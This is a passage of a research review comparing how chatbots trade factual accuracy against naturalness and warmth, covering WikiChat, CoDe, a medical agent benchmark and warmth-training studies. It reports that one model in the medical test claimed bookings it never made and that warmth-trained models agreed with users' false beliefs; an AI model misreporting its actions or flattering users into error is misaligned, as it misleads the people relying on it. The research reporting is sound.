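| Large, more room for evidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The large model does at least as well as the small one on both scores in either setting, but its developer still has to choose between the last two rows.

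The team mostly found no local trade-off in the 540B model's results. Across prompts with and without instructions or extra passages, higher attribution didn't reliably come with lower sensibleness at a fixed level of randomness. The team suspected that the trade-off was mostly absent because space wasn't limited. A model whose input holds the whole conversation and all the evidence doesn't have to give up one for the other.

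So the researchers limited how much conversation and evidence the 540B model received in total. They started with the full conversation and no evidence, then removed turns, oldest first, and added sentences of evidence, so that the share of the conversation kept and the share of the evidence included summed to about 1. With this limit, there was a clear trade-off. As evidence replaced conversation, attribution rose and sensibleness fell, while the harmonic mean stayed roughly the same.

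This shows that evidence and conversation still compete in a large model. However, the limit was artificial, since PaLM had room for about 2,000 word fragments. At the most extreme setting, the model no longer saw even the user's question, so no model could have answered sensibly except by luck. Current chatbots can read far longer inputs and rarely have to choose between evidence and conversation in an ordinary chat. Models trained on FaithDial ignored the conversation even when they had all of it, but that was a result of their training.

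The same reasoning applies to how many passages a chatbot should retrieve. Fetching the three best matches is more likely to catch the right passage than fetching one, but three passages take up more room. Aksitov and colleagues estimated the effect using weighted averages of scores. If a search finds the right passage 60% of the time, for example, the expected score is 0.6 times the score with the right passage plus 0.4 times the score with a wrong one. They concluded that retrieving more passages can often raise attribution and lower sensibleness when space is short, but they didn't test this with a working search system.

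### Choosing among several replies

Generating several replies with a small model and selecting the best one can make up for the model's size. Aksitov and colleagues took replies that the 8B model had written from seven different prompts, all of which included the right evidence. For each conversation, they discarded replies with a sensibleness score below 0.5 and kept the remaining reply with the highest attribution score. The selected replies scored about as well as ordinary replies from the 540B model.

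Generating seven replies with an 8B model takes roughly a tenth of the computation of generating one with a 540B model (7 × 8 = 56). This estimate excludes scoring the replies, for which the team used a large PaLM model. Because that scoring would cancel the saving, they suggest training a small model to imitate the large judge.

The result also somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the same automatic scores were used to choose and grade the replies. Selection had its own trade-off, since choosing by attribution alone gave higher attribution but lower sensibleness than discarding the senseless replies first. Still, this is an easy way to choose among drafts, which *Fine-Refine* doesn't use because it always keeps the last one.

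### Adding facts to models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper allows another comparison by size, this time with perplexity and human ratings. Before the model replies, their method picks relevant facts from a database and gives them to the model, along with a version of the conversation in which names replace the pronouns. The table shows each score without and with this help. Flan-T5-Large has about 0.8 billion parameters, ChatGLM-6B about 6 billion and Flan-T5-XXL about 11 billion.

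| Model and test set | Fact score | Perplexity | Human fluency (0–2) | Human coherence (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large, OpenDialKG | 67.76 → 74.25 | 18.37 → 20.22 | not rated | not rated |
| ChatGLM-6B, OpenDialKG | 70.91 → 76.46 | 12.98 → 14.41 | 1.91 → 1.97 | 1.99 → 1.98 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, OpenDialKG | 69.29 → 77.77 | 23.37 → 20.03 | 2.00 → 1.97 | 1.56 → 1.47 |
| Flan-T5-Large, HybriDialogue | 60.04 → 74.41 | 30.89 → 34.01 | not rated | not rated |
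| ChatGLM-6B, HybriDialogue | 46.58 → 59.10 | 23.66 → 26.03 | 1.99 → 1.96 | 1.90 → 1.94 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, HybriDialogue | 53.06 → 69.34 | 37.47 → 32.48 | 1.69 → 1.85 | 1.66 → 1.55 |

Perplexity rose for the two smaller models and fell for the largest on both test sets. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to smaller models sometimes failing to understand the facts and writing unpolished replies. If that explanation were complete, the trade-off would already disappear at 11 billion parameters.

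An intermediate version of the method casts doubt on this. When Flan-T5-XXL received the facts but kept the original conversation, its perplexity on HybriDialogue rose from 37.47 to 41.35. It fell to 32.48 only after names replaced the pronouns in the conversation. The added facts apparently caused problems for the larger model too, at least on that test set, and something about the rewritten conversation made its wording more predictable.

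The human ratings don't follow perplexity closely either. On OpenDialKG, fluency ratings changed by at most 0.06, in the opposite direction from what perplexity would suggest. The largest model's coherence fell by about 0.1 on both test sets even though its perplexity improved. With 50 rated replies per system, differences this small could be chance. The strongest finding in the table is that all three models became much more accurate. People rated replies from only two of the models, and neither showed a clear drop in fluency.

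### WikiChat's verified replies

WikiChat, a chatbot from Stanford that relies on Wikipedia, came out three months after the PaLM study. Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *WikiChat*, report that it almost never hallucinates and talks as well as the model it runs on. Unlike *Fine-Refine*, it doesn't repair a faulty reply. It collects verified facts and writes a new reply from them, in seven stages:

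1. Write a search query and retrieve passages from Wikipedia.
2. Summarise the relevant parts as bullet points.
3. Have the language model answer the user from memory.
4. Split that answer into claims that make sense on their own.
5. Check each claim against Wikipedia and keep only the supported ones.
6. Draft a reply from the bullet points and the surviving claims.
7. Comment on the draft's relevance, naturalness, repetition and handling of dates, score each from 0 to 100, and rewrite it.

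The last stage uses multi-criteria feedback after the factual questions are settled, and this feedback covers only how the reply reads. It raised naturalness, relevance and informativeness by 0.1 to 0.4 points on a 1-to-5 scale. In *Fine-Refine*, by contrast, a single rewrite has to fix both the facts and the wording.

For the evaluation, GPT-4 played a curious user in conversations on 60 topics. Crowd workers checked the claims in the replies against Wikipedia, and GPT-4 rated the conversation. The arrows run from each model on its own to WikiChat built on that model:

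| Model | Supported claims | Natural (1–5) | Informational (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.1% → 97.3% | 5.0 → 4.9 | 4.8 → 4.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.4% → 89.2% | 5.0 → 4.9 | 4.5 → 4.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | 40.9% → 91.1% | 4.5 → 4.8 | 4.0 → 4.3 |

LLaMA-7B improved on every measure, but Semnani and colleagues trained it on conversations from the GPT-4 version, so it learned from better writing as well as more accurate facts.

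The GPT-4 version of WikiChat gained 31 points of accuracy and lost about 0.1 in naturalness, which is strictly a trade-off but a very favourable one. Its lower informational score is partly an artefact of the scale, which measures whether a reply contains a suitable amount of information, true or not. A chatbot can therefore score higher by inventing details about an obscure horse race than by admitting it found nothing. WikiChat also made more claims per reply than GPT-4 alone, 3.6 on average compared with 2.5, so it didn't become accurate by saying less.

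The trade-off appears in Atlas, an older system that also retrieves passages but lacks these precautions. 88.8% of its claims were supported, but it scored only 3.8 for naturalness and 2.8 for information. Semnani and colleagues found that it mainly copied from the passages without matching the tone of the conversation.

They also tested WikiChat on people. Forty participants each chatted with either WikiChat or GPT-4, without knowing which, about a recent event of their choice. WikiChat had 97.9% of its claims supported and an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, while GPT-4 had 42.9% and 3.4. The topics suited WikiChat, since GPT-4 had no access to recent news, and with about 20 people per chatbot the difference in ratings is far less secure than the difference in accuracy. But these people clearly didn't find the more accurate chatbot worse to talk to. (Some of those who praised GPT-4 had received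 plausible falsehoods and hadn't noticed.)

The drawback of WikiChat with GPT-4 was its speed. It took 26.6 seconds per reply, compared with 5.8 for GPT-4 alone, and five participants complained about the wait. The small trained version took 7.6 seconds. It skipped the written comments on the draft and merged the last two stages, with no drop in the scores. A model can apparently learn to write the polished reply directly if it has enough examples.

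### Collaborative decoding from 3 to 14 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues' CoDe also promises to escape the trade-off. It mixes the model's word scores with and without the evidence, and the weight on the version with evidence is

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta\, C^{k}}{C^{c} + \delta\, C^{k}} \qquad\qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{\mathcal{H} + \eta}} \qquad\qquad \delta = \gamma\, e^{\text{JSD}}$$

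$C^k$ is the model's confidence about the next word when its input includes the evidence, and $C^c$ is its confidence when its input is only the conversation. Confidence is high when the top word has a high probability $p_{\max}$ and the entropy $\mathcal{H}$, which measures how widely the probability is spread, is low. The small constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ, and $\gamma$ is a fixed setting.

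With $\gamma = 3$, equal confidence and perfect agreement give $\alpha = 3/(1+3) = 0.75$. Before counting any disagreement, $\alpha$ rises to 6/7, or about 0.86, if the evidence doubles the model's confidence, and falls to 0.60 if the evidence halves it.

Yang and colleagues ran CoDe and its rivals on FaithDial conversations with three sizes of Qwen2.5, which makes the experiment a useful test of scale. These are the changes relative to greedy decoding. "Faithful" is the percentage of replies that a judge model accepted, "fit" is similarity in meaning to the conversation, and "creative use" rewards drawing on the evidence without copying it:

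| Method and measure | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (top-k), faithful | −5.1 | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Random sampling (top-k), creative use | +8.3 | +5.0 | +4.5 |
| Context-aware decoding, faithful | +0.9 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| Context-aware decoding, fit | −3.9 | −3.1 | −0.8 |
| CoDe, faithful | +2.4 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| CoDe, fit | +2.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| CoDe, creative use | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

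As the model grew, the loss of faithfulness from random sampling nearly disappeared, while more than half of the gain in creative use remained. Random sampling also lowered a second measure of faithfulness by 9.7, 3.2 and 0.4 points as model size increased. This is the best evidence that a local trade-off shrinks with size, because only the model changed while the method and the conversations stayed the same.

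Context-aware decoding, which exaggerates the influence of the evidence, made replies fit the conversation less well, but this effect was smaller in larger models. At 14 billion parameters, however, it no longer made replies more faithful by this measure. A larger model already follows the evidence well, so exaggerating the evidence's influence achieves little and still slightly worsens the fit.

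CoDe's advantage shrank too. It improved faithfulness at every size without making replies fit the conversation less well, but at 14 billion parameters all the gains were below one point. With Mistral-7B its creative-use score fell by 2.6 points, so it doesn't avoid the trade-off with every model. CoDe also needs the raw score of every possible next word, which a laboratory can get from its own models but outsiders can't get from a commercial chatbot that only gives them replies.

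### Frontier models in a medical test

The most detailed evidence on 2026 models comes from medical assistants rather than open-domain chat. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had ten models talk with simulated patients in 1,200 scenarios. Each model could look up records, book appointments and request prescriptions. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

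One of these, conversational quality, covers brevity, clarity, a suitable tone and asking one question at a time. The four strongest models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4) scored between 4.40 and 4.69, and nearly all their conversations reached the pass mark of 3. The weakest, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored 3.16 and failed nearly a third of the time. It buried medical advice under stock phrases of sympathy such as "You've got this". It also reported bookings it had never made, a kind of fabrication that was rare in the strongest models. Qwen3-Next-80B has ten times as many parameters as the *Fine-Refine* models, so size alone does not guarantee accuracy or a natural manner.

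Vatanparvar and colleagues see a trade-off between conversational naturalness and comprehensive medical content, citing Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 4.49 for conversation but only 3.82 for clinical helpfulness. The claim is weak as a comparison between models. GPT-5.5 had the best conversation score and the second-best helpfulness score, and across the ten models the correlation between the two scores works out at +0.78, so models that did better on one tended to do better on the other.

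A second experiment is more informative because it holds the model fixed. The team gave Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 additional clinical guidance, which made them ask screening questions before acting and volunteer relevant warnings from the patient's record:

| Quality | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety | 4.18 → 4.47 | 4.04 → 4.34 |
| Triage (judging urgency) | 3.70 → 4.36 | 3.77 → 4.30 |
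| Clinical helpfulness | 4.23 → 4.59 | 4.14 → 4.40 |
| Conversational quality | 4.40 → 4.23 | 4.42 → 4.54 |

Both models became safer and more helpful by similar amounts, but Opus 4.8 became slightly worse to talk to and Sonnet 5 slightly better. All four changes in each column are larger than chance would explain. So a local trade-off can still occur in a frontier model, but the same improvement in content doesn't always cause one. The team's summary, that clinical screening slightly reduces naturalness, applies only to Opus 4.8.

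The size of these changes is uncertain. The scale rewards brevity, so extra questions and warnings could lower the score even if patients welcomed them. Opus 4.8 also graded its own conversations. Clinicians and the judges scored conversational quality within one point of each other in 93% of the conversations they compared, but that agreement is too coarse to confirm a difference of 0.17. Clinical safety is also broader than factuality, because it includes catching drug interactions and recognising emergencies as well as avoiding invented details.

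### What OpenAI reports about ChatGPT

Twice in 2026, OpenAI has claimed that the same model improved in both accuracy and tone. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the model that became ChatGPT's default in March gives more accurate answers, with fewer needless caveats and better conversational flow. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports that the model's hallucination rate fell by up to 26.8% with web search and 19.7% when it relied on its own knowledge.

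GPT-5.5 Instant replaced the previous model in May. OpenAI reports that it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on questions about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects where mistakes can have serious consequences. OpenAI also describes the new model's tone as more natural. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) adds that the model uses fewer unnecessary emoji.

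These figures suggest that a developer can make a chatbot much more accurate from one model to the next without making it sound worse. We can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from shorter answers. OpenAI also describes the new answers as more concise, and a reply with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. If GPT-5.5 Instant made 20% fewer claims overall, a 52.5% fall in false claims would still mean a large drop, of about 41%, in the share of claims that are false.

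The claim about tone is harder to check. OpenAI acknowledged with GPT-5.3 Instant that problems of tone and flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". Both announcements also compare one model with its predecessor, so they concern the global trade-off. They leave open what would happen to the tone of GPT-5.5 Instant if OpenAI pushed that same model further towards accuracy. (What happens to accuracy when a developer trains a model for warmth is a separate question.)

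### Refinement with a frontier model

No published experiment appears to have repeated the *Fine-Refine* test on a frontier model. In such a test, the model would receive factual labels and fluency scores for its own chat replies and rewrite them, and both versions would be rated for accuracy and naturalness.

Several related results suggest that the loss would be smaller in larger and newer models. In the experiments with MARA, the system of specialised agents, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made replies more natural while correcting them, though the weaker Sonnet 3 did not. GPT-5.5 could revise scientific abstracts ten times without damaging them. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints results from the original Self-Refine chat experiments, in which refined replies won 63.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 59.9% for ChatGPT and 74.6% for GPT-4. The strongest model gained most, but the comparisons measured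 overall preference, and nobody checked the facts in the replies.

The more recent *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) examines how four large models, including GPT-5.2, refine their own literary translations. Fluency improved most, style and terminology less, and accuracy least and least consistently. This is nearly the reverse of *Fine-Refine*, where accuracy rose and naturalness fell. The difference may come from the kind of feedback as well as the size of the models. The translation models did best with a general instruction to improve the text, which leaves a model free to polish, and more targeted instructions did not reliably help. *Fine-Refine* gives the model a list of errors instead.

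A frontier model would also bring a new problem, because *Fine-Refine* would rewrite many replies that were already correct. On HybriDialogue, each of Qwen's replies contained roughly four checkable statements, and about 27% of these statements were wrong before refinement. If errors occur independently, only about 29% of replies had no errors. For a model that gets 2% of such statements wrong, the figure would be 92%. For such a model, a rule that leaves correct replies alone could matter more than the design of the feedback.

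## Does training a model to sound warmer make it less accurate?

In most experiments so far, researchers tried to make replies more accurate and checked how this affected the way they sounded. Others have trained chatbots to sound warmer and counted their mistakes. The best-known study found that warmth training made five models less accurate. A later study found similar losses in accuracy after training that added no warmth.

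*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, so that the model seems trustworthy, friendly and sociable. This is different from fluency and naturalness. "Mary Shelley wrote it, in 1818" is fluent and natural but not especially warm. Adding "I'm so glad you enjoyed it!" makes the answer warmer and leaves it just as accurate, so warmth doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

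### What warmth training did to five models

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies in two passes through the data.

The original and warm models answered questions in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA (medical exam questions reworded as chat), 8.4 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), 5.4 on a test of resistance to conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA (general knowledge). The original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%, so these are large increases.

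The team also added remarks to the questions, such as a sign of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.43 |
| Question with deference to the model | 5.24 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, which here means affirming users' beliefs whether or not they are true. A warm model can also be less firm in rejecting a myth without quite endorsing it. In a summary under the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call the claim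 a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing an interesting response.

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points. On plain questions, the average increase was below 10 points in every test, so that range presumably describes particular models, or questions with added remarks.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **General damage.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
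- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- **Fine-tuning itself.** The team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.
- **The training method.** Instructing three models to be warm, with no training at all, also lowered accuracy, though by less and not as consistently.

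### The distribution-shift objection

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data may have reduced accuracy regardless of its tone. ShareGPT consists of multi-turn conversations, while the tests consist of single factual questions. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of text can make it worse at another. This mismatch between training and test data is called distribution shift.

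Suppose a model gets 66% of trivia questions right, and 60% after training on warm conversations. The training taught it a warm manner, but it also pulled the model towards ShareGPT. To separate these effects, a researcher can train a second copy on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. If that copy scores 64%, the loss divides like this:

$$\underbrace{60-66}_{\text{total: }-6} \;=\; \underbrace{64-66}_{\text{training: }-2} \;+\; \underbrace{60-64}_{\text{warm wording: }-4}$$

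These are Shi and colleagues' actual scores for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. They trained three models on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, either with the original replies ("no-tone") or with warm rewrites based on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The two studies shared four question sets, but Shi and colleagues scored the one on conspiracy theories differently, as a test of honesty. Here is the same subtraction for the other three:

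| Model and test | Original | No-tone | Warm | Effect of training | Added effect of warm wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 | −9 | 0 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 | −2 | −4 |
| Llama, MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 | −2 | −1 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 | −9 | +3 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 | −5 | −4 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 | −3 | −1 |
| DeepSeek, TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 | −3 | +1 |
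| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 | −14 | +9 |
| DeepSeek, MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 | −10 | +1 |

The warm models lost 5.9 points of accuracy on average, not far from the 7.43 in the earlier study. But the no-tone models lost 6.3, so warm wording caused no extra loss on average. It did seem to lower Llama's and Qwen's TriviaQA scores by about 4 points each, although with 500 questions a gap of that size could be chance.

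### How far the cold models answer the objection

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their cold models on the same conversations. If distribution shift between those conversations and the tests were enough to cause the errors, the cold models should have made more errors too, but they mostly didn't. Distribution shift alone therefore can't explain the results for Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

The reply is weaker for small models. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train cold versions of Llama-8B or Mistral-Small, and all of Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models have about 8 billion parameters. Llama-8B was also the only model whose general knowledge suffered, as we would expect if fine-tuning had damaged it.

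Cold isn't neutral either. A direct, concise style suits factual questions, so it may have cancelled some of the damage from the mismatch. In that case the gap between warm and cold would combine a cost of warmth with a benefit of coldness. The GPT-4o comparison has another flaw, because the team had to train the cold version at a lower learning rate (0.1 against 0.25 on OpenAI's scale), and a gentler training run may simply have changed the model less. (The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had cold versions of only the two open models.)

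Shi and colleagues also trained on nearly five times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, counting repeats, and at twice the learning rate used for the open models. Heavier training probably causes more forgetting, so their 6.3 points can't simply be subtracted from the earlier study's 7.43.

Training on their no-tone data wasn't neutral, since it made the models less empathetic as well as less accurate. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rates the empathy of replies to mental health questions from 1 to 5, the models' scores fell by 0.22, 0.91 and 0.36. ChatGPT wrote the no-tone replies, while a later model rewrote the others. If rewriting improved the replies in other ways, it could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth.

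Ordinary training data may also teach sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. On two of three sycophancy tests, scores rose in every family after the models learned from example conversations, before any training on human preferences. Scores fell on the third test, which measures whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure.

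The differences between the tests matter even more. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues found the harm in free-text answers. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoided multiple choice because warmth training makes models worse at following its format, which can look like a loss of ability. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test covers opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, not factual mistakes. The original models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time on that test, so they had little room to become more sycophantic.

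The no-tone models were therefore never tested on the combination that produced the largest losses in the earlier study, a user who is both upset and wrong about a fact. Shi and colleagues did add emotional remarks to questions for some other models, which they had trained on data closer to the tests. Sad remarks lowered accuracy in medical reasoning by 14 points for the original Llama and 5 for the warm version. For DeepSeek, the losses were 9 points for the original and 4 for the warm version. Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite, though Shi and colleagues' result comes from 100 medical questions and different training data.

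### Warmth without fine-tuning

Instructions offer another way to test the objection, because they leave the model's parameters alone. Shi and colleagues compared a minimal prompt with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions, and with a "selective" prompt that reserves warmth for emotional subjects. These are the percentages correct:

| Model and test | Minimal | Warm everywhere | Selective |
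|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 73.2 | 62.0 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TruthfulQA | 82.0 | 80.9 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 91.5 | 84.6 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 66.4 | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 74.3 | 57.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.0 | 64.6 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical reasoning | 43.4 | 21.7 | 46.0 |

Llama lost 16 points on TruthfulQA and half its score in medical reasoning, and training data could not have caused either loss, so the paper's title overstates its results. But Llama also gained 26 points in mathematics, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the long prompt giving a weak model some structure. The prompts also differ in more than warmth, since only the minimal one asks for accuracy. Part of GPT-4o-mini's loss on TriviaQA may come from strict marking that rejects correct answers in chattier wording.

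In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) changed warmth more directly, by shifting the internal activity of Llama 2 7B in a chosen direction while it answered. When they raised warmth from 61.5 to 66.0, sycophancy barely changed, from 85.0 to 84.5, though it was already near its ceiling. Lowering sycophancy to 46.0 cut warmth to 26.5. The two traits overlap inside this model, so training away one may also reduce the other.

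### Matching the data and the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from ten collections that resemble the tests. In its "adaptive" version, replies are direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm with mistaken users, professional in medicine and safety, and warm only for emotional support. The changes from the original models were:

| Measure | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
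|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.26 | +0.03 |
| Replies that resist the user's opinion | 3.7% → 9.6% | 6.4% → 7.9% | 4.3% → 5.6% |
| Honesty under pressure (points) | −8 | +20 | −6 |
| TruthfulQA (points) | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| TriviaQA (points) | +1 | +3 | −4 |
| MedQA (points) | −4 | −2 | −4 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that this training improves both empathy and reliability on the targeted tasks. The results support this for Llama's empathy and resistance to users' opinions, but Qwen became less empathetic and MedQA scores fell for all three models. The losses are mostly smaller than after ShareGPT training. This may be because the data matched the tests, but the models were also trained on less than a third as many examples, which left less opportunity for forgetting. There is no version of this dataset without the warm tone to show which explanation is right.

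The honesty test pressures a model to assert falsehoods, for example by asking for an article that calls the Moon landing a hoax. When Shi and colleagues made every reply in the same set warm, honesty fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. The adaptive version did better with all three models and in all three ShareGPT comparisons. The conversations were the same each time, so tone seems to matter here. The improvement could come from less warmth or from the examples of firm correction.

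Cheung and Yang's results also suggest that the content of warm examples matters. They rewrote one set of conversations in different ways, trained models on each version, and measured how easily the models gave in to harmful requests. Ordinary warm rewriting made two of the four models easier to manipulate than before. When the examples showed a warm assistant calming a blunt, sceptical user, all four became harder to manipulate and still sounded warmer. Cheung and Yang didn't test factual accuracy this way, but a similar set of examples could show a warm assistant disagreeing with a mistaken user.

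Shi and colleagues report a single reinforcement learning run with Qwen2.5-7B. A judge model rewarded empathetic replies, with smaller reward terms for length and quality. Empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while TriviaQA and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points and TruthfulQA and mathematics scores stayed level. They ran no comparison with a neutral reward, so by their own argument the losses can't be attributed to empathy. Tencent's *RLVER* (2025) raised the same model's score on an empathy test from 13.3 to 79.2 and largely preserved its mathematics and coding performance. That result fits this pattern but doesn't cover factual recall.

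### A control that changes the model equally

A better experiment would have GPT-4o rewrite each ShareGPT reply twice, once to make it warmer and once to change the wording but keep the tone. The researchers would then train one copy of a model on each set, with identical settings. Before comparing the copies' errors, they would check that both had changed from the original model by about the same amount and that only one had become warmer.

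That last check needs a good measure of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues scored warmth by how much more probability GPT-2 assigns to a text after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said", and confirmed with human raters that their models sounded warmer. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the score matched human judgments of which reply was more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. A researcher who relied on the score alone could easily mistake a change in length for a change in warmth.

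The same design would suit *Fine-Refine*, where every correction is also a rewrite. Alongside the corrected reply, the model would produce a second version that changes about as many words but keeps every factual claim, including the false ones. If both versions sounded equally stiff, the rewriting itself would be the cause. If the corrected one sounded stiffer, the difference would come from correcting the facts.

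## How much naturalness is a correct fact worth?

Any method that combines accuracy with naturalness trades one against the other at some rate. A weighted reward sets this rate explicitly. *Fine-Refine* leaves it to the rewriting model, so the rate can be seen only in the results. On OpenDialKG, for each tenth of a point of naturalness lost, Qwen gained about 23 points of fact score, Llama about 2, and Mistral less than 0.01.

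Chen and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because factual errors can mislead users and are "typically judged more harshly" than slight drops in quality. They don't cite a source for the second claim or test it. Even if it is true, it can't justify every rate of exchange between quality and accuracy, and Mistral's looks hard to defend.

### Do people punish false statements more than bad writing?

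Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came close to testing the claim directly. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions. Some answers contained deliberate factual errors, and others were correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. They had 377 crowd workers compare the answers in pairs, and 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare a sample of 200 pairs.

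The results are Elo ratings, as in chess. If two versions have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the share of comparisons that A should win, counting a tie as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

These are the ratings for the answers of about 100 words:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
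| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

The crowd workers slightly preferred answers with major factual errors to answers with bad grammar. By the formula, the false answer would win 51% of the time among crowd workers but only 22% among experts. The major errors were easy to spot, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Length mattered even more to the crowd workers, who rated a correct answer of about 50 words at 970, below the longer answer with major errors.

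The claim holds only for the experts, not the crowd workers, and even then it depends on the size of the error. The experts marked down one minor error, such as a wrong number, about as much as spelling mistakes. Some versions appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons, so small differences between versions mean little. Grammar mistakes are also much more noticeable than the slight stiffness of a refined reply, so people would probably mark down the stiffness less.

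Wu and Aji conclude that crowd workers rarely check facts. Asking them and GPT-4 to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately made GPT-4 better at assessing accuracy but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements.

### Which qualities drive an overall rating?

A regression can estimate how much each quality counts when people give a single overall score. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted one to the ratings behind the naturalness scale. It predicted the overall scores from five qualities, with a correlation of 0.97. The weights differed between raters. One put most emphasis on naturalness, while another paid more attention to whether the reply used the supplied fact.

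Truth isn't one of the five qualities, so the formula gives a false reply the same score as a true one with the same ratings on all five. Mehri and Eskenazi read the high correlation as a sign that their list is thorough. But the raters gave the overall score after answering the other questions and were told to take those answers into account, and none of the questions asked whether the reply was true.

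*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how factual errors affect ratings of overall quality. One group of crowd workers marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated the overall quality of the texts by their own standards. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, not conversations. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less.

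A low weight could mean that people don't mind errors or that they don't notice them. A second experiment suggests that they don't notice them. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either confidently or hesitantly, then compared the crowd workers' error counts with their own careful checks. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in confident texts. Confidence also correlated with overall quality (0.68), though better texts may simply have sounded more confident.

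The crowd workers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind, and this noise makes a regression underestimate the weight of factuality. The low figure therefore partly reflects how hard factual errors are to spot, and it is weak evidence of how much people would care if someone pointed the errors out.

### Citations and apparent usefulness

Citations ought to help, because they let a reader check an answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, sent 1,450 questions to each of four search chatbots. Human annotators rated the usefulness of each answer, then opened the cited pages to see whether they supported it:

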